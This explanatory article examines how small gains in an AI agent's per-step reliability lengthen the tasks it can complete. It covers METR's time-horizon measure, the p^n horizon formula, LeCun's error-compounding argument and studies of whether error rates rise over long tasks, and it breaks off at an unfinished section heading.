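# How small gains in per-step reliability lengthen the tasks an AI agent can complete

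## What are steps, benchmark scores and task horizons?

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model works through a task by taking one action after another, such as opening a file, running a command or sending a message. Long tasks need many actions, and often one bad action is enough to spoil the result. Suppose one agent takes the right action 95% of the time and another 99% of the time, and both get a task that needs 50 actions. If every action has to be right and neither agent can repair a mistake, the first agent's chance of finishing the task is 0.95^50, or about 8%. The second agent's chance is about 61%, although it is only four percentage points more reliable per action.

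The example assumes that somebody has already decided what counts as one action and what counts as a finished job. It also assumes that the number of actions in the job is known, but for real jobs that number is not given.

### How an agent works

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by adding tools, which are functions the model can call to look something up or change something, and a control program, called a harness or scaffold, that runs the model and the tools in a loop. *Sapien* (2026), a paper on software that enforces rules on agents, describes the usual loop. On each pass, the harness gives the model the user's request and the history of earlier tool calls and their results. The model then outputs either the next tool call or a statement that the task is complete. If it outputs a call, the harness executes it, adds the result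 to the history and starts the next pass.

An agent fixing a bug might list the project's files in its first call, open the most likely one in its second, change a line in its third and run the tests in its fourth. If a test fails, the error message goes into the history, and the agent uses it to make another edit in its fifth call. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) treats this feedback as the defining property of an agent. A script that carries out the same actions whatever happens lacks it, as does a chatbot's answer to a single question. The loop stops when the model outputs a final answer or the run hits a limit, such as the cap on the number of passes in the small research prototype in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026).

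An action can go wrong even when the command is typed correctly. According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a model has to choose the right subgoal, pass the right values to the tool, recognise when an observation is incomplete or hostile, keep track of what matters and stop for the right reason. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sorted 32 failed runs by OpenAI's model o1. In half of them, the agent had stopped too early, either giving a nonsensical answer or not checking its solution.

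### What counts as a step

A step is one action or decision by an agent within a task. The per-step success rate, p, is the probability that the agent gets one step right. Analysts differ in how finely they divide a task into steps. In *Sapien*, a step is one pass through the loop. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026), a study of agents' use of computing resources, counts two steps in each pass. The model reasons in the first, and the tools run in the second, which can include several tool calls at once. The robot-control software in *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) allows exactly one tool call per pass, because the consequences of physical actions are hard to predict.

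METR's own tests show how much step counts can differ. For most models, Kwa and colleagues used a simple scaffold in which the model writes one command and the scaffold runs it. For o1 they used a more elaborate scaffold, in which the model writes a plan, proposes six commands and gives each command two scores, and the scaffold then runs the command with the highest average. An analyst could count this as one step, because only one command runs, or as nineteen, by counting the plan, the six proposals and the twelve scores separately.

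A value of p means little without the size of the step. An agent that gets 99% of its actions right has a 61% chance of finishing a job of 50 actions. If each step is a bundle of ten actions, the job has five steps and p is about 90%. If each action counts as two steps, the job has 100 steps and p is about 99.5%. The chance of finishing is the same in both cases. Step size also changes how large the gap between two agents looks. An agent that gets 95% of its actions right trails one that gets 99% right by four points per action, but by about 30 points per ten-action step (60% against 90%).

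The number of steps also depends on who does the work. METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents often take fewer actions than people do on the same task, since they can write a program in one go and have less to look up. Two agents may well need different numbers of steps too. Comparing agents on tasks of a given length therefore requires a measure of length that doesn't depend on the agent.

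### What a benchmark score is

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking each one. *AgBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents on personal devices, runs its tasks in a typical way. Each task has its own container, an isolated computing environment with the files and programs it requires. The instructions stay the same while the agent loops until the task completes or the run terminates, and the environment returns to its starting state before the next run. In METR's suite, code marks each result. On a pass-or-fail task, a run that goes wrong at the third step and one that goes wrong at the forty-eighth both count as failures.

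A benchmark score is usually the percentage of tasks that the agent got right. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* points out that most public scores are a single percentage for the whole benchmark, with no breakdown by task. That percentage depends on both the agent and the choice of tasks. In tests by Kwa and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 100% on questions that take a person a few seconds, 58% on a varied set of software tasks and 4% on a set of eight-hour research problems. Mixing the three sets in different proportions could give the same model almost any overall score.

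A percentage score also stops showing improvement once a model gets nearly everything right, and scores on a new, harder benchmark aren't on the same scale as scores on the old one. These problems led METR to look for a different unit.

### How METR builds a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues rated each task by how long it takes a skilled person, then estimated the task length at which a given AI agent succeeds half the time. They called this length the agent's 50% time horizon.

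The initial set had 170 tasks, nearly all from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Sixty-six are short "single-step" tasks, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four file names, which takes a person about three seconds. Mid-length tasks include writing a program that converts data from one format into another when the conversion rules must be worked out from examples (56 minutes). One of the eight-hour tasks is to speed up a financial simulation thirtyfold by writing custom code for a graphics chip.

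METR requires each task to be a coherent unit that doesn't split trivially into independent pieces. It would not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because they are a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

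To time the tasks, METR paid professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt the longer ones, while its own staff did those that take a few seconds. The researchers used more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, an average that one very slow attempt doesn't raise much. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks for which they had no usable human time. They left out failed attempts, partly because people often failed for reasons that don't apply to a model, such as giving up to move on to better-paid work. They acknowledge that this probably makes the longest tasks look shorter than they are, since fewer than half of the human attempts at many of those tasks succeeded.

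Each agent then attempted every task about eight times, and the researchers marked each result as a pass or a fail. For tasks scored on a sliding scale, they set the pass mark at a level that represented human performance. They gave less weight to tasks in large families of near-copies.

The last stage was to fit a curve to each agent's results:

P = σ(β · (log h − log t))

P is the agent's predicted chance of completing a task, t is the time a human takes to complete it, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1 and equals one half when its input is zero. The fitting procedure finds the values of h and β that best match the agent's passes and fails. When t equals h, the input is zero and P is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The value of β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

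METR estimates an average β of roughly 0.6 on its suite, with task length measured in doublings. An agent with a one-hour horizon at 50% success would then have a 35% chance of completing a two-hour task, a 23% chance on a four-hour task and a 77% chance on a 15-minute task. Its chance would reach 80% on tasks of about 12 minutes. This agrees with direct measurements by Kwa and colleagues, who found that the horizon at 80% success is four to six times shorter than the horizon at 50%.

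The curve comes from item response theory, which examiners use to relate a candidate's ability to a question's difficulty, and it does not model steps. It assumes that difficulty for an AI rises evenly with the logarithm of human time, so that going from one hour to two is as hard as going from ten to twenty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tests this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI models and finds that it fails between about two and thirty minutes of human time, where tasks barely get harder for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

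### What the time horizon does and does not measure

The hours in an agent's time horizon measure a task's difficulty by how long a human expert would need to complete it. METR says they do not measure how long the agent can work by itself, which is the most common misreading. On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people, so an agent may finish a "two-hour" task in much less than two hours. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* also warns against treating the horizon as the time a supervisor can safely leave an agent alone, because many uses demand far better than 50% reliability and real work is messier than the test tasks.

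A task's length also depends on who is timed doing it. Kwa and colleagues compared outside contractors with the maintainers of one of METR's own code repositories on the same repairs, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The agents' success rates were in line with the contractors' times but lower than the maintainers' times would predict. The comparison covered only a handful of repairs, but METR reasonably concludes that a two-hour task takes two hours for a new hire or a freelancer, and less for someone who knows the project.

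A 50% success rate is an average, and an agent's chance of success can differ widely between tasks of the same length. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had an even chance of success, six attempts at a task would all succeed for only about one task in 64. The example of the two agents leaves out this variation because it uses a single error rate for all steps.

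Long horizons are hard to measure because measuring them requires enough tasks that are longer still. In May 2026 METR added a notice that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks. In November it published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended tasks.

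### Why the size of a capability step matters

A capability step is the difference in ability between one AI model and the next one that a developer trains or releases. Some people hope that developers can keep these steps small enough to test each new model, and survive any failures it causes, before building the next. Developers would also need enough time between steps. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode about AI systems that help to build their successors, Rodriguez worries that each faster generation leaves less time to check the new model. They would also need to measure each step. Kwa and colleagues note that many leading developers have committed to choosing safeguards based on measured capabilities, and the most readily available measurement is often a benchmark score. On a test of single actions, the two agents with the 50-action job would score four points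 apart, but on the job itself they are 53 points apart. A small rise in a benchmark score may therefore not mean a small capability step.

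## How much longer a task does a small gain per step buy?

In the job of 50 actions, increasing the share of right actions from 95% to 99% raised the chance of finishing from about 8% to about 61%. That comparison keeps the length of the job fixed. We can find how much longer a job the better agent can take on by fixing the success rate instead and letting the length vary.

### The horizon formula

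Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, a study of how many steps language models can carry out in a row, derive the relation in a few lines. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, whatever happened on the steps before. It then gets two steps right with probability p × p, and n steps right with probability p^n. The step horizon H at a success rate s is the length at which that probability has fallen to s:

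p^H = s

Taking the logarithm of both sides gives H · ln(p) = ln(s), so

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

At p = 95% and s = 50%, this is −0.693 divided by −0.0513, or 13.5 steps. The agent completes a 13-step task 51% of the time and a 14-step task 49% of the time.

When p is close to 100%, ln(p) is approximately −(1 − p), the negative of the per-step error rate. The 50% horizon is then about 0.69 divided by the per-step error rate, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the horizon. An agent that errs on 1% of its steps has a horizon of about 69 steps, and an agent that errs on 0.5% has a horizon of about 138.

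The table gives the horizons at several per-step success rates, along with the gain, in percentage points, that would double them.

| Per-step success rate | Per-step error rate | 50% step horizon | 80% step horizon | Gain that doubles the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.0 | 0.3 | 20.7 points |
| 80% | 20% | 3.1 | 1.0 | 9.4 points |
| 90% | 10% | 6.6 | 2.1 | 4.9 points |
| 95% | 5% | 13.5 | 4.4 | 2.5 points |
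| 98% | 2% | 34.3 | 11.0 | 1.0 point |
| 99% | 1% | 69.0 | 22.2 | 0.5 points |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 692.8 | 223.0 | 0.05 points |

An agent's horizon doubles when its per-step reliability p rises to √p, because two steps at √p are as likely to both succeed as one step at p. Doubling the horizon takes a rise in reliability from 95% to about 97.5%, or from 99.9% to about 99.95%.

### Why the starting point matters

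Raising per-step reliability from 95% to 99% lengthens the 50% horizon from 13.5 steps to 69 and the 80% horizon from 4.4 steps to 22.2. Both grow by a factor of 5.1. The factor is ln(0.95) / ln(0.99) at every success rate s, because ln(s) appears in the horizon both before and after the gain and cancels in the ratio.

Raising per-step success from 95% to 99% multiplies the horizon by 5.1, but raising it from 50% to 54%, also a gain of four points, multiplies it by only 1.12. The first change removes four of every five errors, while the second removes four of every fifty. At high success rates, the horizon grows by almost exactly the ratio of the old error rate to the new one. Cutting errors from 5% to 1% gives a ratio of 5, close to the true factor of 5.1. The approximation is rougher at lower success rates, where cutting errors from 50% to 46% gives a ratio of 1.09, against a true factor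 of 1.12.

Sinha and colleagues also estimate that a very small gain in per-step reliability p adds roughly ln(2) / (1 − p)² steps per unit of p. This is about 2.8 extra steps per percentage point at 95% and about 69 at 99%. Because the rate rises with p, the rate at the starting point underestimates larger gains. Going from 95% to 99% adds 55 steps, not the 11 implied by the rate at 95%.

The abstract of the same paper uses the phrase "exponential improvements" for gains in task length, as does *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), which builds on it. "Exponential" is misleading here because the formula makes the horizon grow hyperbolically with accuracy, as Sinha and colleagues themselves write beside it. An agent that makes a tenth of the errors can complete a task ten times as long. The gain from 99% to 99.9% is small when measured as 0.9 percentage points, but it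 requires removing nine in ten errors. The formula doesn't account for how hard those errors are to remove.

### Changing the size of a step

The gap in per-step reliability between two agents, in percentage points, depends on how finely the analyst divides the task into steps, but the ratio of their horizons does not. If a step contains ten actions, an agent that gets 95% of its actions right has a 50% horizon of 1.35 steps, and one that gets 99% right has a horizon of 6.9 steps. If each action counts as two steps, the horizons are 27 and 138 steps. The second agent's horizon is 5.1 times as long in both cases.

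This is because bundling k actions into one step turns p into p^k, and ln(p^k) is k · ln(p). Both horizons shrink by the factor k, which cancels in their ratio. The ratio of error rates changes with bundling, from 5 for single actions to 4.2 for bundles of ten, so ln(p) is a better basis for comparing agents on coarse steps.

A claim that a new model can complete tasks five times as long therefore holds however steps are counted, whereas the gap in percentage points between the two models' per-step success rates depends on what counts as a step. But this is true only if both agents would divide the task into steps in the same way. An agent that needs 25 actions for a job and gets 98% of them right finishes it about 60% of the time, and so does an agent that needs 50 actions and gets 99% right. The first agent has twice the error rate per action, but it needs half as many actions.

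### Steady growth from shrinking gains

Suppose an agent's 50% horizon starts at one step and doubles at regular intervals. After t doublings it is 2^t steps, and putting that into the formula shows what per-step success rate the agent needs:

p = 2^(−1/2^t)

A horizon of 4 steps requires a per-step reliability of 84.1%, and one of 8 steps requires 91.7%. Further doublings require 95.8% (16 steps), 97.9% (32), 98.9% (64) and 99.5% (128). The gain needed for each doubling is roughly half the previous one, falling from 7.6 percentage points to half a point.

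Sinha and colleagues apply this to METR's finding that time horizons doubled about every seven months. If step horizons grew at that rate, scores on a single-step test would rise 7.6 points in one seven-month period and half a point in another a little over two years later, although the step horizon would double in both. Someone who saw only the single-step scores would conclude that progress had nearly stopped, which is the "illusion" in their title.

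Steady doubling of the horizon makes the per-step score flatten, but a flattening score can also mean that progress has nearly stopped. If an agent at 95.8% gains only 0.2 points in the next period, instead of the 2.1 it needs to double its horizon, the horizon grows only from 16 steps to about 17. The two cases look much alike on a chart of scores that runs up to 100%. METR's horizons are measured in human working time, so the argument applies to them only if the number of steps an agent needs grows in proportion to the time a person needs, which the formula can't establish.

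### The same equation as a forecast of failure

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, drew a very different conclusion from the same arithmetic in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard (LeCun, 2024). He had already made the case in March 2023 at a New York University debate on whether language models need sensory grounding. His argument concerned autoregressive language models, which write their output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and feed each token back in as input for the next. If each token has probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. LeCun concluded on his slide that such models "are doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

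*Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) treats each token as a step and gives the length at which half of all answers are wrong as about 70 tokens for an error rate of 1% and about 700 for 0.1%. These lengths are the same quantity as the horizons in the table. At 1% per token, an answer of 1,000 tokens would be correct about once in 23,000 tries.

The Japanese web page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces a thread in which LeCun granted that training can make the error rate e smaller, and that training on human feedback may do so too, but insisted that neither removes the exponential decay. *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a supporter of his argument who said that halving the error rate would be an outstanding feat, but that it "merely doubles" the length of coherent text.

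Sinha and colleagues present the same fact as good news. LeCun holds the error rate fixed and lets the length grow, so success goes to zero, while Sinha's group holds the success rate fixed and lets the error rate fall, so the length grows without limit. The equation doesn't settle the dispute, which is over how fast error rates fall compared with the length of the work people want done. "Doomed" follows from (1 − e)^n only if e cannot fall below some floor, and the slide doesn't give one. Still, the pessimists are right that no error rate above zero is low enough for every length, and the length shrinks fast when the job requires a success rate above 50%. An agent that gets 99.9% of its steps right can manage 693 steps at 50% success but only 10 at 99%.

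### What the formula assumes

Both sides assume that steps are independent, so an error on one doesn't make an error on another more likely, and that every step is equally hard. They also assume that the agent never recovers from a mistake and that any mistake ruins the whole task. Sinha and colleagues make these assumptions only for this calculation, and go on to measure models whose accuracy does not stay constant. LeCun seems to have become more explicit about the assumptions too. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, his slide at a New York University seminar in September 2025 included the words "assuming independence of errors".

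Miranda accepts the algebra but doubts that errors are "unrecoverable". He proposes testing the formula against a two-state model, in which a system that has gone wrong has some chance of recovering at each step. Agents that repair their mistakes can last much longer than p^n predicts. The formula's other simplifications make it less accurate even when the agent repairs nothing.

### One weak step

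Suppose a task has 20 steps: 19 routine edits to a program and one step of working out what the customer meant. The agent gets each edit right 99% of the time but the other step right only 50% of the time. It finishes the task with probability 0.99^19 × 0.5, or 41%.

Suppose a new model makes a tenth as many errors on the routine steps, raising their reliability from 99% to 99.9%. In the table, that change multiplies the horizon by ten, but here the chance of finishing the task rises only from 41% to 49%. If longer tasks also have a weak step in every block of 20, the length the agent can complete half the time grows by a factor of about 1.24. Raising the weak step's reliability from 50% to 60% would have helped about as much.

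If the new model instead improves only the weak step, raising it to 99%, the agent finishes 82% of the time. It completes twice as many tasks, although the average success rate over the 20 steps has risen only from 96.55% to 99%. The average per-step rate is therefore of rather little use for predicting how much the next gain will help, unless one knows which steps cause the errors.

Language models' errors may well be bunched like this. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025), a reply to the "doomed" argument, offers a formula with two error rates. One applies to a small number k of key tokens, which hold a long text together. The other, much lower, applies to the remaining n − k tokens, where grammar and the text so far leave little room for a mistake. If an answer of 1,000 tokens has 10 key ones, with an error rate of 1% on those and practically none on the rest, it has a 90% chance of being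 correct. With a 1% error rate on every token, the chance would be 0.004%. In this model, the horizon shortens with the number of hard decisions, and length itself hardly matters. For an agent, the number of actions would then be a poor measure of task length.

### The O-ring theory

Economists used this arithmetic decades earlier to study the organisation of work. In *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, Kremer (1993) modelled production as a series of n tasks that must all go right for the product to keep its full value. The name comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because cold weather made one kind, the O-rings, malfunction. Each worker has a skill q, and expected output is proportional to all the q's multiplied together. A firm can't make up for a low q by hiring more workers. For example, Kremer notes that two mediocre chefs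 do not replace a good one.

Kremer wanted to explain why small differences in skill might go with enormous differences in income. He cites price-adjusted output per person in the United States as twenty times that of Bangladesh. If production took 50 tasks and capital played no part, workers who were about 6% better at each task would be enough to produce a gap that size. He offers this as one mechanism among several, and notes that each of the facts he explains could have other causes.

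His definition of q also loosens the horizon formula's assumption that errors are fatal. A q of 95% can describe a worker who does the task perfectly 95 times in 100 and otherwise ruins the product, or one who always leaves the product with 95% of its value. Either way, 50 such tasks leave an expected 8% of the full value, so the multiplication works without fatal errors as long as the damage multiplies. With workers of the first kind, though, about 8 products in 100 are perfect and the rest are worthless, while with the second kind every product has about 8% of its full value.

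The theory also explains why the weak step in the 20-step task limits the gains from improving the other steps. In Kremer's model, a better worker at one task adds more when the workers at the other tasks are good, so firms group workers of similar skill. Similarly, the tenfold cut in routine errors added 8 points to the agent's chance of finishing when the weak step succeeded 50% of the time. If the weak step succeeds 99% of the time, the same cut adds 15 points, from 82% to 97%. A gain in per-step reliability can therefore help little in one AI model and more in a later one that also fixes a weak step.

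### When one step depends on another

Multiplying the p's is correct only if a step is as likely to succeed inside a longer task as on its own. *h1* (2025), a study of training language models on longer problems, tests this directly on school maths questions. The model answered 82.8% of single questions correctly. Multiplying gives 68.5% for chains of two questions and 56.7% for chains of three, but the model got only 35.1% and 20.1% right.

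The researchers then trained the model on single questions only, and its accuracy on them rose by four points, to 86.8%. By the formula, accuracy on chains of two should have risen by about seven points, but it rose by two, from 35.1% to 37.1%. They conclude that raising per-step accuracy may not be enough to lengthen the tasks a model can do, and that the model also needs training on long problems.

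The chains were short and the model was fairly weak even on single questions, so the result may not carry over to an agent that gets 99% of steps right. The result also doesn't show that one error makes the next more likely. If the model got the first question right as often as it did alone, it got the second right only 42% of the time, but the second may be harder because the model has to use its answer to the first, a step the single-question score leaves out.

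## Does an agent's error rate stay the same as a task goes on?

The horizon formula uses one per-step success rate for the whole task. The chained maths questions in *h1* gave a reason to doubt this, but they couldn't show whether the model got worse as it went on or the later questions were just harder. To find out, researchers need to mark every step of a task whose steps are about equally hard. The whole-task success rate isn't enough, because it falls with length even when the error rate per step stays constant. For example, *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) reports that models' accuracy on arithmetic procedures drops by about 43% on average between 5 and 95 steps, but a constant error rate could produce a drop of that size.

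The hazard rate is the chance that an agent will fail in the next stretch of a task, given that it hasn't failed so far. The horizon formula holds only if this rate is constant.

### A task that tests only execution

Sinha and colleagues built a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave the model a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn they sent one word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and reply with only the new total. They marked a turn as correct if the model had updated its own previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. They also recorded how often a model had made no mistakes up to a given turn.

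The tests covered seven open-weight models (models anyone can download) from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but larger models lasted many more turns than smaller ones. Even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. By the formula, a model with a constant 99% success rate per turn would take 69 turns to reach that point. Reaching it within 15 turns implies an average success rate of about 95.5% per turn at best.

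Part of the gap between the first turn and the later ones arises because the total starts at zero, so on the first turn the model only has to copy a number from the dictionary. When the researchers tested the parts separately, models looked up numbers and added pairs of numbers almost perfectly, even over long runs. Their accuracy fell slowly when they kept a running total of numbers given to them directly, and it fell further on the full task. Models seem to struggle with looking up numbers while keeping the total, which the first turn doesn't test.

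### Self-conditioning

Accuracy per turn also kept falling as the task continued. This could be because the model had more text to read on each turn, or because that text contained its own mistakes. To separate the two, the researchers rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong. Even when the history was fully correct, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, so length alone lowers accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as they planted more errors. They call this effect self-conditioning, and suggest that it arises because models are trained to predict the most likely next piece of text, and after many wrong answers, another wrong answer is likely.

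Making the model bigger solved the problem of length but not of errors in the history. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when their history was correct, but they got worse as the share of planted errors in it rose.

In the formula, one mistake ruins the task, so self-conditioning doesn't shorten the horizon it gives. The chance of completing n steps depends only on the error rate of a model that has made no mistakes yet, and for the three largest models that rate barely changed over 100 turns. Self-conditioning matters for tasks in which an agent can still correct a mistake, because it makes the agent more likely to add new ones.

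Sinha's group also read annotated records of failed runs from three agent benchmarks. They judged that something like self-conditioning was involved in about 20% of the failures on GAIA (research questions), 33% on WebShop (simulated online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household chores). In one typical case, a shopping agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. The researchers caution that deciding whether a given step in such tasks is correct is a matter of judgment.

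Other work on agents suggests the same. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) estimates that a step off the usual solution path raises by 22.7 percentage points the chance that the next step is also off it, though an unusual step isn't necessarily wrong. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) proposes a "stickiness ratio", the error rate after a wrong step divided by the error rate after a right one. A ratio above 1 would show that errors come in runs, but not that one causes the next. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reviews several such results and objects that most of them don't show that one error causes another. Errors aren't spread randomly across tasks, and a hard task can produce both an early error and a late one.

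### Does thinking cure it?

Thinking models write out their reasoning before they answer, and their developers train them by rewarding right answers. When Sinha's group switched on thinking in the Qwen3 models, accuracy at turn 100 stayed level even if every earlier answer in the history was wrong. The models' reasoning did not refer back to those answers, which may explain why they did not lower accuracy. Telling models to recheck their total on every turn did not reliably help. Some Gemma models did better at first and then ran out of room for text, while the thinking models gained almost nothing and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while rechecking.

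Thinking may not solve this problem on other kinds of task. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, showed 11 reasoning models a wrong solution to a problem, told them to check it and then asked them to solve the problem themselves. On hard questions from a 2024 mathematics competition, Qwen3-32B solved 65% with no draft and 41% after reading one wrong draft. OpenAI's GPT-5 went from 88.8% to 88.1%, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 98.8%. On the following year's questions, GPT-5 fell from 87.5% to 81.7%. Because the models were told to check the draft, they could not simply ignore it, as Sinha's thinking models seem to have done with their old answers. The strongest models lost little accuracy, but Cheng's group tested them only on competition mathematics.

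Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, found that a thinking model can carry exact numbers through a long chain of steps. They had gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a standard hash function, through 196 tool calls, each of which needed numbers from earlier ones. Of 34 runs that gave a final answer, 21 were right, which corresponds to an average success rate of 99.75% per call. Another 71 runs never gave an answer. Counting them as failures lowers the share of correct runs to 20% and the per-call rate to 99.2%, though some of those 71 were development runs that the researchers had cut short.

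The model's success rate collapsed when the software removed its earlier reasoning from the history. Moving the same text into the model's visible replies did not help, and the model then usually failed within the first 12 to 24 calls. Sinha's thinking models did well without their earlier reasoning, so neither less history nor more is better in general. Shortening the history to the last few turns helped with the running total, where the model needs only the latest total. Mittal's *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tested shortened histories on three of four other kinds of task and found that they made success fall faster as tasks got longer.

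### How many steps in one turn?

Sinha's group also measured how many numbers a model could add in a single reply while getting the total right at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even very large models could add no more than about six. With it, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro added 120, xAI's Grok 4 added 384, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 added 432 and OpenAI's GPT-5 added 2,176.

By the horizon formula, a model that completes 120 steps with 80% success has a per-step success rate of 99.81%, and one that completes 2,176 steps with 80% success has a rate of 99.99%. The two models would score less than 0.2 percentage points apart on a test of single steps, yet one completes a task 18 times as long. This is the clearest experimental support for the idea that tiny per-step differences can matter a lot, although the per-step rates come from the formula, not from direct measurement. The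 test also had only 20 to 50 trials per model, and it marked only the final total, so errors that a model corrected along the way didn't count. In principle, a model could also learn to add a list in parallel rather than step by step.

All of these models date from 2025. No repeat of the ranking on the frontier models of 2026 seems to have appeared.

### Which errors become more common?

A single per-step error rate can hide differences between kinds of mistake. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, a 400-step bookkeeping task and scored each part separately. At each step, the model had to number the record, process it and say whether it had seen the same code before. It made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps, and its processing errors stayed at about 0.4% to 0.5% of steps. But the hazard rate for errors in spotting repeated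 codes rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second.

Some of that rise came from harder questions. Codes that had last appeared 150 or 300 steps earlier could only come up late in the task, and the model often missed them. For codes seen 5 or 40 steps earlier, it did no worse in the second half than in the first. But it wrongly claimed to have seen a new code before 39 times in 3,740 chances in the second half, compared with once in 3,860 in the first. By then it had many more old codes to confuse with new ones, so these questions had become harder too.

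Serval then added ten to one number in the model's own numbering, which had shown no errors until then. In all 20 runs, the model carried on from the wrong number and never corrected it. When a reminder of the right number came before each later message, the model returned to the correct count within two steps.

Errors can also cluster at particular steps. *LEAD* (2026) found that errors on long puzzles fell mostly on a few hard steps, even when the prompt included the solution strategy. Several of Pai and Xian's failed runs skipped exactly rounds 40 to 47 of the function's 64 rounds, which would be very unlikely if the chance of error were the same at every step.

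Mittal's data can seem to support both a constant and a rising error rate. Across nine mostly older models, constant per-step decay fitted the success rates best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. Yet the average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 44% in the last. Mittal interprets this as a rising hazard rate, but accuracy late in a run includes runs that have already gone wrong. If an early mistake makes every later value wrong, accuracy will fall even when the hazard rate is constant. Mittal also reports an average per-step success rate of 61% and projects a 42% chance of completing eight steps, although 0.61^8 is about 2%. Averaging over very unequal models and tasks might explain the difference.

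### Does success fall faster than the formula predicts?

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) argue for faster decay using a much larger set of more realistic tasks. They ran ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, 23,392 runs in total. With a simple agent loop, average success was 76.3% on tasks that would take a person up to 5 minutes, 59.8% on tasks of 5 to 30 minutes, 50.5% on tasks of 30 minutes to 2 hours, and 52.1% on tasks of over 2 hours.

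One paper concludes that success falls faster than geometric decay, the p^n pattern that a constant error rate would produce. Its test assumes that a medium task takes twice as many steps as a short one, and a long task four times as many. If 76.3% of short tasks succeed, geometric decay predicts success on 58% of medium tasks and 34% of long ones. But the actual figures are 59.8% and 50.5%, so on average success falls more slowly than geometric decay predicts.

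Because the ten models differ so much, it is fairer to apply the rule to each model and then average the predictions, which gives 62% for medium tasks and 46% for long ones. Six of the ten models did worse than predicted on medium tasks, but only two did on long tasks. Khanal and colleagues illustrate their claim with two of the weaker models. One is Mistral Nemo, which completed 12.1% of medium tasks when the rule predicted 28.6%. On long tasks, the rule predicts 8.2%, and Mistral Nemo again completed 12.1%.

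The very long tasks fit the claim even less well. Their success rate was 52.1%. The predicted rate would be 46% even if they needed no more steps than the long tasks, and near 21% with the paper's estimate of about 60 steps, roughly 12 times as many as a short programming task.

Human working time is probably a poor guide to the number of steps in these tasks. Some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes need only four to eight tool calls, and the models' average partial-credit score in that field fell only from 0.74 on short tasks to 0.71 on very long ones. In software engineering it fell from 0.90 to 0.44. Differences between tasks of the same length also make the average success rate fall more slowly as tasks get longer. If an agent always solved half the tasks of each length and never solved the other half, its success rate would be 50% at every length.

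Khanal and colleagues attribute faster decay to positively correlated errors, meaning that an agent that has made one mistake is more likely to make another. But at a fixed average error rate, positive correlation slows the decay. Suppose an agent gets each of two steps right 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, it gets both right 81% of the time. If they always occur together, it gets both right 90% of the time, because the errors fall in fewer runs. Success falls faster than geometrically only if an agent that has made no mistakes so far becomes more likely to make one as the task goes on.

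The same paper reports that GLM-4.5 Air, one of the stronger models, failed before finishing the first part of the task in 1% of runs on short tasks and 25% of runs on very long ones. The paper interprets this as a sign of correlated errors, but it could equally mean that the longer tasks were harder from the start.

### What a rising error rate does to a small gain

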